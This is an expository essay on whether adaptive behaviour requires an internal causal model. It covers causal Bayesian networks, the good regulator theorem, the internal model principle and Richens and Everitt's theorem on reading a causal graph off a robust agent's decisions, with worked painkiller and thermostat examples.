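# Does adaptive behaviour require an internal causal model of the environment?

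## The question, and the concepts needed to answer it

Animals, doctors and computer programs can often still choose well after something in their surroundings changes. Control theorists, philosophers and machine-learning researchers have all asked whether this requires a causal model. A causal model is a graph of which variables directly influence which, with probabilities attached, that can be used to predict what happens when somebody changes one of the variables from outside.

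Richens and Everitt (2024) give a simple example in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, the slides for a conference talk on their paper of the same name. A computer program that serves as a medical assistant has learned from records of patients' symptoms, treatments and diseases. People in those records take painkillers when they feel ill, so painkiller use is a good sign of illness. Then a user reports that her doctor has prescribed painkillers for recurring headaches. She now takes them whether or not she feels ill, so they no longer indicate illness. A program that has learned only the correlation will overestimate how ill she is. If it has also learned that illness leads to painkiller use, and not the other way round, it can ignore the painkillers and rely on her other symptoms.

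The computer scientist Judea Pearl argued in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) that a system needs a causal model to cope with many changes of this kind. He wrote that robustness "requires a causal model of the environment", because one cannot tell from correlations which mechanism a change has affected. The opposing view is that other learned regularities may be enough. In their paper, Richens and Everitt point to trained agents that adapt to a wide range of tasks without having been designed to learn or reason with causal models. Causal models are also hard to learn, and they seem more powerful than most tasks require. The roboticist Rodney Brooks went further and argued that a robot could act well with no internal representation of the world.

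Arguments about this question can easily assume their conclusion. Transportability theory identifies the causal knowledge needed to apply a conclusion from one setting to another, but it supposes that all the learner's assumptions are causal constraints. Neural networks have many other inductive biases, which favour some solutions over others, and Richens and Everitt note that ruling these out in advance would be "proof by assumption". Their theorem, which shows that a causal model can be recovered from the decisions of a sufficiently adaptable agent, does not make that assumption.

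### Causal models and interventions

Let X = 1 mean that a person takes a painkiller and Y = 1 that the person is ill, and suppose that a very large survey finds these proportions (the numbers are invented):

| | Y = 0 (well) | Y = 1 (ill) |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 (no painkiller) | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| X = 1 (painkiller) | 0.15 | 0.35 |

A Bayesian network is a graph of arrows without cycles, plus a probability for each variable given its parents, the variables whose arrows point into it. Multiplying these together gives the probability of any combination of values:

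P(v₁, …, vₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(vᵢ | paᵢ)

Two networks fit the survey. In the network X → Y, half of all people take no painkiller, and the chance of being well is 0.8 without one and 0.3 with one. In the network Y → X, the chance of being well is 0.55, and the chance of taking no painkiller is about 0.73 for the well and 0.22 for the ill. Multiplying the probabilities in either network reproduces all four entries, so further surveying would not favour one over the other.

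They come apart when somebody intervenes. The notation do(X = x) stands for fixing X at the value x from outside, whatever X would otherwise have been. To predict the result, one strikes out the factor for X, sets X to x in the remaining factors, and leaves those factors alone. A Bayesian network is a *causal* Bayesian network if this recipe gives the right answer for every intervention on every set of its variables. Here the recipe gives:

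| Quantity | If X → Y | If Y → X |
|---|---|---|
| P(Y = 0) under do(X = 0) | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| P(Y = 0) under do(X = 1) | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| P(X = 0) under do(Y = 0) | 0.5 | 0.73 |

If illness causes painkiller use, taking away everyone's painkillers leaves as many people ill as before, but if the painkillers cause the illness, perhaps because of a bad batch, taking them away cures many people. The direction of causation is not *identifiable* from the survey, meaning that the survey data are not enough to determine it.

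Fixing a value is the bluntest kind of intervention. A *local intervention* applies some function f to a variable's value without looking at any other variable, which Richens and Everitt write do(V = f(V)). The new probability of a value v is the total old probability of all the values that f sends to v:

P(v | pa; σ) = Σ P(v′ | pa), summed over every v′ with f(v′) = v

where σ names the intervention. Fixing a variable is the case where f is constant; shifting a position by two metres is another, and so is turning every 0 into a 1 and the reverse. Suppose a perverse clinic does this last thing to X, and withholds painkillers from everyone who would have taken them while giving them to everyone else. If Y → X, only 20% of the people now on painkillers are ill. If X → Y, 70% of them are.

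The restriction to local interventions ensures that every intervention makes sense whatever the causal graph is. An intervention that made Y depend on X in a new way would create a loop if Y already caused X, so proposing it assumes that Y does not cause X. *Mixtures* of local interventions also make sense for any graph. In a mixture, intervention σᵢ happens with probability pᵢ, and the resulting distribution is the weighted average Σ pᵢ P(v | σᵢ). For example, adding random noise to a measurement is a mixture of shifts.

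A *shift* is a change in the environment between learning and use. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021), Schölkopf and colleagues treat differences between environments as interventions on one or several causal variables or mechanisms, and much of the later theory does the same. Changes in which variables exist, or in how cases are selected into the data, do not fit this treatment naturally.

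### Decisions, policies and regret

A *causal influence diagram* adds two kinds of variable to a causal Bayesian network: a decision, which the agent sets, and a *utility*, a number that measures how good the outcome is for the task. By convention, a square marks the decision, a diamond marks the utility, and circles mark the other variables. Dashed arrows into the square show what the agent can observe before it decides. For the medical assistant, the decision D is a diagnosis of "ill" or "well", and a dashed arrow runs from X to D. Both D and Y have arrows into the utility U, which is 1 if the diagnosis is right and 0 if it is wrong.

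The agent's *policy* π(d | pa_D) is the rule that turns what it observes into a choice. *Regret* is the shortfall in expected utility against the best possible policy π*:

δ = E[U under π*] − E[U under π]

(Some theorems about agents with many goals measure regret as a proportional loss in the probability of success instead.)

Now suppose everyone is put on painkillers, do(X = 1). In the survey, 70% of people on painkillers were ill, so an assistant that relies on the survey always says "ill". If illness leads people to take painkillers (Y → X), only 45% of people are ill after the change, so the best diagnosis is "well" and the assistant's regret is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. The opposite mistake, saying "well" when painkillers do make people ill, has a larger regret of 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40.

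Under do(X = 0), however, "well" is the better diagnosis whichever way the arrow points, with a 0.8 or 0.55 probability of being right. An assistant with the wrong causal model therefore has no regret. Good performance after one change can thus be poor evidence of what the agent knows, and the theorems require low regret over a large family of changes.

They also mostly require it to be *zero-shot*, meaning without any further learning in the changed environment. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already had some treatment. The treatment has cured some diseases and caused side effects, both to an uncertain degree (a mixture of interventions). The doctor knows what the treatment was, but she cannot relearn the job by making random decisions and watching who gets better. Formally, the policy becomes π(d | pa_D, σ), which takes the shift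 σ as an input. Telling the agent about the shift strengthens the argument that a causal model is necessary. An agent that can cope without being told could also cope when told, by ignoring the information, so any knowledge needed when the agent is told is also needed when it isn't.

### What observation leaves open

The survey's inability to distinguish X → Y from Y → X is an example of a general problem. Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels. Questions of *seeing* are about how an observation should change our beliefs, such as what a symptom tells us about a disease. Questions of *intervening* are about what would happen if we did something. *Counterfactual* questions are about what would have happened had things gone differently, given what did happen, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache.

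*On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates all three levels with an imaginary drug. A quarter of the population has a natural resistance to a disease. The drug helps resistant patients and harms everyone else, and doctors mostly prescribe it based on a symptom that only resistant patients show. In the records, 74% of patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not, so the drug looks excellent. Yet if a health official relied on these records and gave the drug to everybody, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody took it. Of the untreated patients who died, the drug would have saved only about 2%, so the doctors were prescribing rather well. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, give a starker example, in which a clinic gives the better of two treatments only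 to its oldest patients, none of whom recover.

Observations almost never settle the effects of interventions. This follows from the *causal hierarchy theorem*, which Bareinboim and colleagues prove for structural causal models. These are more detailed than causal Bayesian networks because they give each variable as an exact function of its causes and of unobserved background factors. One level "collapses" into the level below if any two models that agree on every lower-level question must also agree on every higher-level question. By the theorem, the models in which any collapse occurs form a set of measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of containing a collapse.

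For seeing and intervening the result is stronger still, with no exceptions, and the main idea of the proof is short. Take any model in which some variables depend on each other. Build a rival in which a single hidden factor sets all the variables at once, with the right frequencies, and none of them influences any other. The rival matches every observation, but in it an intervention on one variable does nothing to the rest. The painkiller survey has such a rival too. In it P(Y = 0) stays at 0.55 under do(X = 0), just as when Y → X, while P(X = 0) under do(Y = 0) is 0.5 and not 0.73. (A model without any dependence needs a different trick, which is to add an influence that cancels out in the observed data.)

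Causal conclusions can still be drawn, but they require experiments or assumptions as well as observations. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) include this requirement in their description of the field in *Causal Inference*. Under some assumptions, observations are enough to determine the whole model. This is the case if every relation is linear, the noise does not follow a bell curve and there are no hidden common causes. However, in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) prove a topological version of the theorem and conclude that statistical evidence can never verify assumptions strong enough to justify causal inferences from observations in general.

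The difference between interventions and counterfactuals matters less for adaptation, but it limits what a causal Bayesian network contains. Suppose the recovery rate is 50% both with and without a treatment. The treatment may do nothing, or it may save the half of patients who would otherwise die and kill the half who would otherwise live. An ordinary trial could not distinguish these possibilities, and the same causal Bayesian network fits both. But a patient who took the treatment and died would have died anyway in the first case and would have lived without it in the second. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) includes a similar quantity, the probability that a person would get diabetes if physically active but not otherwise. A researcher may assume this probability is zero, but no trial can measure it.

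The causal hierarchy theorem shows that a learner restricted to passive observation, with no further assumptions, has no basis for predicting the effects of interventions in general. This does not prove Pearl's answer, because an agent that has to act needs only the best choice in each case, not a prediction of every effect. Under do(X = 0), for example, the best diagnosis was the same in both rival models. Whether good choices over a wide enough family of shifts determine a whole causal model requires a separate argument.

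### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Even if that argument succeeded completely, it would still be unclear what the agent has. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the mechanisms that drive the environment from the causal model of them that the agent maintains. When they design an agent, they can give it such a model. When somebody else has trained the agent, we have to find out whether it has one, and "the agent has a causal model" can then mean at least three things.

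It can mean that an outsider could compute the model from the agent's behaviour. Suppose a printed table contains only the right diagnosis for the painkiller case under each intervention. Anyone who knows that one of the two rival networks is correct can look up do(X = 1) and infer X → Y if the diagnosis is "ill" or Y → X if it is "well". Richens and Everitt call a policy and a causal model *informationally equivalent* when both can be used to answer the same questions, and their theorem applies to an agent in this sense. They also describe such an agent as having "learned" a causal model, which suggests something stronger to most readers.

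Having a causal model can also mean that particular states inside the system correspond to the model's variables and the influences between them. Two systems that behave identically could differ in whether they have such states.

The most demanding reading is that the system uses the information it holds to make its choices. A network's internal state might reveal whether the patient is ill even if the network doesn't use that information to reach its diagnosis. The natural test is to alter the internal state and see whether the choice changes to match. Richens and Everitt cite such an experiment on a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Altering the network's internal record of the board changed the moves it predicted. An *internal representation*, in the full sense, is a state that stands for something in the environment and that the system uses as such, so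 evidence for one has to support both parts of this definition.

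## What theorems about control say: regulators as models

The idea that success requires a model is older than the modern theory of causal models. In the 1970s, several researchers tried to prove it for *regulators*, devices or organisms that keep some quantity steady while their surroundings disturb it. Examples include a thermostat and the part of a cow's brain that keeps its blood at a constant temperature.

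### The good regulator theorem

The best-known attempt to show that control requires a model comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to show that model-making, previously seen as optional, is necessary for good regulation. They concluded that the brain, if it is a successful and efficient regulator for survival, must learn by forming models of its environment.

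Their set-up has three variables. S is the state of the system, R is the regulator's action, and Z is the outcome, which S and R together determine. In one of their examples a hunter shoots at a pheasant: S covers the bird and the gun, R is what happens in the hunter's brain, and Z includes whether the shot hits. The state S varies at random with fixed probabilities, and a regulator is a rule P(R | S) that gives the probability of each action in each state. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome as small as possible:

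H(Z) = −Σ P(z) log₂ P(z)

Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are. It is zero if the same outcome always occurs. Conant and Ashby chose it because it also works for outcomes that have no numerical scale, such as the species of fish in a trawler's net.

Suppose a gardener looks at the weather and then decides what to do with a greenhouse. Frost comes on half of all days, and mild and sunny weather on a quarter each. The table gives the resulting temperature (the numbers are invented):

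| | Heat | Do nothing | Open the vents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | 20° | 12° | 5° |
| Mild | 28° | 20° | 20° |
| Sunny | 35° | 28° | 20° |

The proof begins with a regulator that sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another in the same state. Suppose the gardener heats in frost and opens the vents in sun, but on mild days tosses a coin to decide between heating and doing nothing. The temperature is then 20° with probability 7/8 and 28° with probability 1/8, which gives an entropy of 0.54 bits. Shifting probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one always lowers entropy. (If the two are equally likely, a shift in either direction lowers it.) If she stops heating on mild days, the entropy falls to zero, so the coin-tossing regulator was not optimal. In any state, all the actions that an optimal regulator might take must therefore lead to the same outcome.

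That still allows some randomness. On mild days, doing nothing and opening the vents both give 20°, so the gardener can toss a coin between them at no cost. Conant and Ashby regard this as needless complexity and remove it by picking one of the tied actions. What remains is a function h from states to actions, and that is the theorem: a simplest optimal regulator acts as a deterministic function of the system's state. (The proof also assumes that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes. Here they do, because 20° is the only temperature the gardener can reach in all weathers.)

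This is much weaker than the title suggests. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that it doesn't apply to every good regulator, since the gardener who tosses a coin to choose between tied actions is also optimal. The function also doesn't have to preserve much information about the system. The gardener can act optimally by opening the vents on both mild and sunny days, but someone who saw only the vents couldn't then tell which kind of day it was.

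In some cases the function preserves nothing at all. Suppose the gardener has a cold frame with an insulated lid:

| | Lid closed | Lid open |
|---|---|---|
| Frost | 12° | 2° |
| Mild | 12° | 20° |
| Sunny | 12° | 30° |

Only keeping the lid closed gives an entropy of zero, so the optimal regulator does the same thing in every state. A constant is still a function of the state, so this gardener counts as a "model" of the weather even if she never looks outside. Her plants may die if they need 20°. A commenter on *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a later post that extends the result, objects that low entropy makes the outcome predictable but not necessarily desirable. Conant and Ashby's paper starts with a set of "good" outcomes, but the theorem does not use that set.

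The theorem also assumes that the probabilities of the states stay the same, so it is a poor guide to adaptation. Suppose frost always leads to 12° and sun to 20° whatever the gardener does, but in fog she can produce either temperature. To keep entropy low, she should aim in fog for whichever temperature is already more common. If frosts become more frequent than sunny days, the best action in fog changes, even though her actions in fog have the same effects as before. Conant and Ashby accept that h has to change with the statistics and conclude that a changing system needs a changing model. But they don't show that a regulator that is optimal now can make that change.

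### Remembering before the task is known

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, wrote in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that the original theorem paper's title and summary may be the most misleading he had ever seen in mathematics. He points out that the regulator in the proof receives the system's state directly, so it doesn't need to reconstruct it. A device that merely copied the state to its output could count as a model.

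His first improvement lets the regulator see only some evidence X about the state S and measures success by expected utility. Two observations that give the same probabilities P(S | X) pose the same decision problem, so the action of a simplest optimal regulator depends only on those probabilities. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves a similar result for entropy. As that post stresses, both results are about behaviour, not structure. The regulator behaves *as if* it first worked out P(S | X), but a lookup table from observations to actions would behave identically.

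To reach the inside of the regulator, Wentworth adds a delay. The regulator sees X, stores some summary M of it, and only later receives a second piece of information, Y, which determines the task. By then X is gone and it has to act on M and Y alone. Suppose that a frost-protection device sees the morning sky and learns in the evening which plants are outside. Tender plants are worth covering if the chance of frost is above 0.5, and cheap ones only if it is above 0.75:

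| Morning sky | Chance of frost | Cover tender plants? | Cover cheap plants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cloud | 0.2 | No | No |
| High cloud | 0.2 | No | No |
| Haze | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Clear | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |

If only tender plants were outside, the device could store a single yes or no. Because it might also face cheap plants, it has to distinguish haze from clear sky, but not low cloud from high cloud, since both kinds of cloud lead to the same decision in every task. The smallest sufficient memory therefore has three values, one for each distinct chance of frost.

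The general proof has the same two halves. Wentworth calls the set of tasks rich enough if, for any two observations that give different probabilities for S, there is at least one task in which the best action differs. An optimal regulator must then store different summaries for any two such observations. If two observations give the *same* probabilities, a regulator that stores as little as possible stores the same summary for both, because separate summaries would waste memory. The summaries M therefore match the distributions P(S | X) one to one, a result about the regulator's contents that Conant and Ashby did not have.

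However, the theorem applies only when the regulator is exactly optimal and its memory exactly minimal, which are strong conditions. A device that stored a photograph of the sky would protect the plants just as well, but the theorem does not apply to it because its memory is not minimal. "One to one" is also weaker than it may sound. The frost device could label its three memories A, B and C, without storing the numbers 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, as long as its evening rule treats each label correctly. That rule must also reflect what covering the plants achieves, but the theorem is only about the memory.

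A distribution over states is not a causal model either. If the state consists of painkiller use and illness, the regulator's summary is a table like the one from the earlier survey, which doesn't show the direction of causation. The regulator would need to store something about that direction only if S included it and some task depended on it. Richens and Everitt's theorem can be seen as a more precise good regulator theorem. It also requires success at many different problems, but those problems include interventions.

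Readers of Wentworth's post disagreed about how much he had shown. One commenter took it as a fairly rigorous argument that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build and use internal models of their environments. To apply the theorem to a real network, one would have to identify which parts play the roles of X, M and Y, and show that training comes close to both optimality and minimal memory. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* argues that results of this kind show less. It treats them as corollaries of the minimal map theorem, by which the probabilities P(S | X) are the smallest summary of X that keeps everything X reveals about S. On this view, an agent that maximises utility only has to model utility, so it can succeed by learning how good its options are without learning how the environment works, as "model-free" learning programs do. A commenter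 under the post, evidently Wentworth, fully endorsed this view of the original theorem and "at least somewhat" endorsed it for his own version.

I think the deflationary view is right about a single fixed task, where estimates of utility are enough. Wentworth's rich set of tasks is meant to make such estimates insufficient, because an agent that must be ready for many utilities has to keep whatever any of them depends on.

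### The internal model principle

Engineers have a different complaint, that the good regulator theorem leaves out time and its regulator never observes the outcome. A real thermostat measures the room's temperature and responds to the difference from the set temperature. The *internal model principle*, which the control theorists Francis and Wonham proved for linear systems in 1976, is about this kind of feedback.

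Let x be the difference in degrees between a room's temperature and its target, u the heating, and d a constant disturbance such as an open window. Suppose that

dx/dt = −x + u + d, with d = −10.

A simple controller heats in proportion to the error, say u = −4x. The room settles when −5x − 10 = 0, so it stays 2° too cold. A stronger controller with u = −9x leaves it 1° too cold. No controller of this kind eliminates the error, because without an error it would not heat at all.

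Now add an *integrator*, a variable z that accumulates the error over time:

dz/dt = x, u = −4x − z

This system can come to rest only when x = 0. By then z has reached −10 and the heater supplies exactly the 10 units that the window removes. If somebody opens the window further, so that d = −15, the room cools for a while, z falls to −15, and the error disappears again.

The controller needs something like z because, once the error is zero, it receives no further information from outside, yet it must keep supplying 10 units for one window and 15 for another. So it needs a different internal state for each disturbance, and it must be able to stay in that state by itself. With x = 0, the integrator obeys dz/dt = 0. A constant disturbance obeys the same equation, dd/dt = 0, and this is the sense in which the controller contains a model of it.

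Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, states this idea for plain sets and functions in discrete time. Let α_E be the function that takes the outside source of the disturbance from its state e to its next state, and let γ(e) be the controller's state once regulation is perfect. Then the controller has its own update function α_C such that

α_C(γ(e)) = γ(α_E(e))

and γ sends different outside states to different controller states. In other words, updating the controller gives the same result as updating the outside world and then finding the controller state that goes with it. In the heating example γ(d) = d, and both updates leave everything where it is.

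Linear systems also allow an algebraic argument. The Laplace transform replaces functions of time with functions of a new variable s, so that differentiation becomes multiplication by s and a constant disturbance becomes a multiple of 1/s. Multiplying the transformed disturbance by 1/(s + 5) gives the error for the first controller, and multiplying it by s/(s² + 5s + 1) gives the error for the one with the integrator. If a factor of 1/s remains, the error never dies away. Only the second expression has an s in the numerator to cancel the 1/s, and that s comes from the integrator. Sontag's *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* gives the general version, in which every persistent component of the disturbance needs a matching factor. For example, to cancel a disturbance that oscillates at a certain frequency, the system must contain something that can oscillate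 at that frequency.

The principle needs a further condition, because a system whose output is always zero regulates perfectly and contains no model. Francis and Wonham required regulation to be robust, meaning that it stays perfect when the *plant* (here, the room and its heater) changes. This also rules out a controller that measures the open window and supplies exactly 10 units in response. If the heater is 5% weaker than expected, that controller leaves the room permanently half a degree too cold, while the integrator corrects the shortfall. Conant and Ashby thought that reacting to errors was "primitive" and inferior to reacting to their causes. They were right that a controller that reacts to errors can't respond until an error occurs, but one that reacts only to the cause needs perfect calibration.

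The internal model principle is usually summarised as the claim that a feedback regulator must contain a dynamic model of its environment. The 1976 theorem covers linear systems in which the disturbance comes from a source that runs by itself according to a fixed equation and the error shrinks exactly to zero. It does not imply that a controller that keeps a room within a tenth of a degree has an internal model, though such a controller is good by ordinary standards. Sontag describes the principle as a "mold" for many possible theorems, each with its own technical assumptions. His own version covers some nonlinear systems and replaces robustness with the condition that the output must react to sudden changes in the input. He applies it to a model of how *E. coli* bacteria adapt to a constant level of a chemical, and the model's equations contain an integrator. Wonham writes that the principle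 represents only a primitive "intelligence" and leaves learning and adaptation open.

The model reproduces only the disturbance and contains no information about the room. The same integrator works in draughty or well-insulated rooms, with strong or weak heaters, provided the feedback loop stays stable. Changing the insulation is an intervention on the environment, and the controller adapts to it without representing what the insulation does. So the best-established theorem in this area supports the claim that perfect regulation requires some internal model, but its standard example also shows adaptation without a causal model of the thing being controlled.

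### Beliefs attributed by an observer

More recent work uses a different notion of a model. A system that performs *Bayesian filtering* assigns probabilities to the possible values of a hidden state and updates them as observations come in. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) proves that whenever an autonomous system has an internal model in the control theorists' sense, an observer can interpret that system as performing Bayesian filtering. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues dropped most of the internal model principle's assumptions and replaced probabilities with sets of possibilities. Their theorem covers every successful regulator in a deterministic world with discrete time steps.

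An agent has a state x and its environment a state y, and the two affect each other through actions and sensor readings. An observer picks a set G of pairs (x, y) that count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set of pairs R, lying entirely within G, that the combined system never leaves once it is inside. (R here is a set of states, not an action.) The belief that the observer attributes to the agent in state x is the set of environment states that R allows alongside it:

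ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

Take a thermostat with two states, on and off. The room warms by 1° per step when the heater is on and cools by 1° when it is off. The sensor reads "cold" at 18° or below, "warm" at 21° or above, and "middle" in between. The thermostat switches on at "cold", switches off at "warm", and otherwise stays as it is. If the goal is to stay between 18° and 21°, the interpretation works out like this:

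| State | Attributed belief | Expected after one step | What the reading then implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 18°, 19° or 20° | 19°, 20° or 21° | "Middle": 19° or 20°, stay on. "Warm": 21°, switch off |
| Off | 19°, 20° or 21° | 18°, 19° or 20° | "Middle": 19° or 20°, stay off. "Cold": 18°, switch on |

After each reading, the belief attributed to the thermostat's new state includes everything a careful reasoner would still consider possible, and it may include more. For example, when the heater is on and the sensor reads "middle", a careful reasoner could rule out 18°, but the thermostat's attributed belief still allows it. Virgo and colleagues permit this kind of forgetting because a regulator may not need the extra detail.

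The proof is short because the two descriptions are equivalent. "The system never leaves R" means that if y is compatible with x now, the next y will be compatible with the next x, which is also what it means for beliefs to be updated consistently. R lies within G exactly when every environment state that the agent "believes" possible satisfies the goal attributed to it. An agent is therefore a good regulator if and only if an observer can interpret it as updating beliefs about its environment and always believing that its goal is met.

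This makes the theorem very general but limits what one can learn from it. The thermostat has one switch, and nothing in that switch corresponds to the fact that heating raises the temperature by 1° per step. That fact appears in the observer's description of the room. Virgo and colleagues accept that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the agent, and that another observer could attribute different goals and beliefs to the same device. But they insist that the choice of interpretation isn't arbitrary, because the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real features of how the system behaves.

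Virgo and colleagues give a doorstop as an extreme case. It has only one state, so the theorem assigns it a single belief that never changes, however complicated its surroundings. At the other extreme is a detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects. The beliefs assigned to her would change with each discovery and reflect what she really knows. The theorem does not distinguish between these cases. The researchers suggest that the difference lies in how "intertwined" the agent is with its environment, but they do not yet have a measure of this.

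The environment in the theorem doesn't have to be the one the agent is actually in. If the thermostat would also succeed in a fish tank, an observer can equally interpret it as having a model of the fish tank. To work out any of these beliefs, the observer must already know how the environment responds to the agent's actions, so applying the theorem to the thermostat can't reveal this to someone who doesn't know it.

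## How a causal model can be read off an agent's decisions

A thermostat can keep rooms with very different insulation at the right temperature, but only while its switch controls a heater. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, imagines connecting it to an air conditioner instead, so that it cools the room further whenever the temperature drops. An agent that kept succeeding after every rewiring of this kind would have to know which mechanism does what. Richens and Everitt made this idea precise by proving that if an agent copes with enough changes to its environment, an outsider who doesn't know the environment's causal structure can infer that structure from the agent's choices.

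### The theorem and its assumptions

Richens and Everitt treat the agent as a *policy oracle*, a black box that receives a description of a shift and returns a policy for the shifted environment. Their Theorem 1 concerns an oracle that is optimal, meaning it has zero regret, under all mixtures of local interventions. For almost all decision tasks that meet two assumptions, this oracle's policies determine the causal graph over all the ancestors of the utility and the joint probability distribution of those ancestors.

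A variable's ancestors are its parents, their parents, and so on. The utility's ancestors include whatever influences success, directly or through other variables. They also include whatever the agent observes, because observations influence the decision and the decision influences the utility. For the medical assistant, illness and painkiller use are ancestors, but the colour of the patient's coat is not.

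One assumption is that the decision does not influence anything in the environment that influences the utility (Desc_D ∩ Anc_U = ∅, where Desc_D is everything downstream of the decision and Anc_U is everything upstream of the utility). Most prediction tasks satisfy this assumption, including diagnosis, because diagnosing a patient with an illness doesn't cause the illness. A thermostat violates it, because its heating changes the temperature that determines its success. Richens and Everitt expected that this assumption could be dropped, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, have since proved a version of the result for decisions that do affect the environment.

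The other assumption, *domain dependence*, is that the best policy depends on how the environment's variables are distributed. It implies that no option is best in every possible state. If one were, an agent could adapt perfectly by always choosing it, without knowing anything about the environment. The gardener could do this if keeping the lid of her cold frame closed were best in all weather.

The outsider must also know the utility function in advance and have a list of the environment's variables, each with a finite number of possible values. The list has to include every common cause of the variables on it. She does not need to know any of the arrows or probabilities. The agent does not need to observe every variable on the list. It only has to respond well when somebody intervenes on the variables and tells it about the intervention.

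The family of shifts also includes *masking*, which hides some of the agent's usual observations. Richens and Everitt count masking as a local intervention. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a blog post about the paper, argues that it isn't one, because it changes what the decision depends on, not the hidden variable's value. The objection seems right, but it doesn't invalidate the proof. It means that the agent must cope with masking as well as local interventions.

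### Finding one probability

In the central step of the proof, the outsider infers a probability from the agent's choice between two options. In the painkiller survey, suppose an assistant earns 1 for each correct diagnosis. The outsider wants to know p = P(Y = 0) under do(X = 0), the chance that people are well once nobody takes painkillers. It is 0.8 if X → Y and 0.55 if Y → X.

A diagnosis under do(X = 0) doesn't distinguish the two cases, because "well" is the best guess in both. So the outsider mixes do(X = 0) with an intervention under which "ill" is the best guess. With probability q she takes everybody off painkillers, and with probability 1 − q she makes everybody ill, do(Y = 1). She tells the assistant the value of q but not which of the two happened, and she hides the patients' painkiller use.

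A patient can now be well only if the first intervention happened, so the probability that the patient is well is qp. When q is 0, the assistant should say "ill", and when q is 1 it should say "well". It should switch when being well and being ill are equally likely:

qp = 1/2, so p = 1/(2q)

If painkillers cause the illness (X → Y), the switch comes at q = 0.625, and the outsider calculates p = 1/1.25 = 0.8. If the illness causes painkiller use, the switch comes at about q = 0.909, which gives p = 0.55. The outsider has learned the result of an experiment without seeing any patients. Similarly, a seller who raises the price until a buyer refuses can find out how much the buyer is willing to pay, even though each answer is only a yes or a no.

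The general version replaces probabilities with expected utilities. Let σ be the intervention of interest and σ′ one that fixes the environment in a state where a different option is best. Domain dependence guarantees that such a state exists. Write Δ₀ for the advantage, under σ′, of the option that is best there over the option that replaces it at the switch. Write Q for the same difference under σ. At the switch the two options are equally good, so

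qQ + (1 − q)Δ₀ = 0, which gives Q = Δ₀(1 − 1/q)

The outsider can calculate Δ₀ from the utility function because nothing is random under σ′. In the example, Δ₀ = 1 and a switch at q = 0.625 gives Q = −0.6, which is the advantage of "ill" over "well" when 20% of people are ill and 80% are well. Each option's expected utility is linear in q, so the lines for any two options cross at most once, and an optimal agent never returns to an option it has abandoned.

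To find the switch, Richens and Everitt draw many values of q at random between 0 and 1 and record how often the agent picks the option that is best under σ′. In the example it says "ill" for 62.5% of the draws. (If the agent is perfectly consistent, repeatedly halving the interval is faster, and ten questions are enough to locate the switch to within a thousandth.)

The calculation also shows why the outsider has to know the utility. Suppose the assistant earns 1.91 for correctly saying "well" and 1 for correctly saying "ill". If illness causes painkiller use, the assistant will switch at q = 0.625, the same point at which an assistant with equal rewards would switch if painkillers caused the illness. An outsider who assumed equal rewards would therefore infer the wrong direction of causation. Levine notes that an outsider cannot recover an agent's goal and model together from behaviour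 without further assumptions, because many pairs of a goal and a model lead to the same behaviour.

### From one probability to the whole graph

A single probability does not establish a causal arrow. To find out whether X influences Y, the outsider compares the chance of being well under do(X = 0) and do(X = 1). To find out whether Y influences X, she has to learn about painkiller use, which the utility doesn't depend on directly, so she lets the assistant see X again. She mixes do(Y = 0), with weight q, with an intervention that makes everybody ill and takes away their painkillers, and looks only at the diagnosis the assistant gives to patients without painkillers.

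Let r be P(X = 0) under do(Y = 0). Well patients without painkillers turn up with probability qr, and ill ones with probability 1 − q. The assistant switches when these are equal, so r = (1 − q)/q. The four experiments give these results:

| Probability sought | Mixed with | If X → Y | If Y → X |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(Y = 0) under do(X = 0) | do(Y = 1) | Switch at 0.625: 0.8 | Switch at 0.909: 0.55 |
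| P(Y = 0) under do(X = 1) | do(Y = 0) if X → Y, do(Y = 1) if Y → X | Switch at 0.714: 0.3 | Switch at 0.909: 0.55 |
| P(X = 0) under do(Y = 0) | do(X = 0, Y = 1) | Switch at 0.667: 0.5 | Switch at 0.579: 0.73 |
| P(X = 0) under do(Y = 1) | do(X = 0, Y = 0) | Switch at 0.667: 0.5 | Switch at 0.818: 0.22 |

(In the second row, the outsider doesn't have to know the arrow beforehand. She asks the assistant for its guess under do(X = 1) and mixes in whichever intervention calls for the opposite one.)

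If the first two results differ and the last two agree, the arrow runs from X to Y. If the first two agree and the last two differ, it runs from Y to X. These results also give all the probabilities the network needs. If a hidden factor caused both painkiller use and illness, changing either one would not affect the other. An outsider who left that factor off her list would then conclude that the two were unrelated, so the list has to include common causes.

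With more variables, the outsider tests for one arrow at a time. To test whether X is a parent of Y, she changes X while holding all variables except Y fixed, and checks whether the probability of Y changes. If it does, X is a parent of Y, because with the other variables fixed, X can only influence Y directly.

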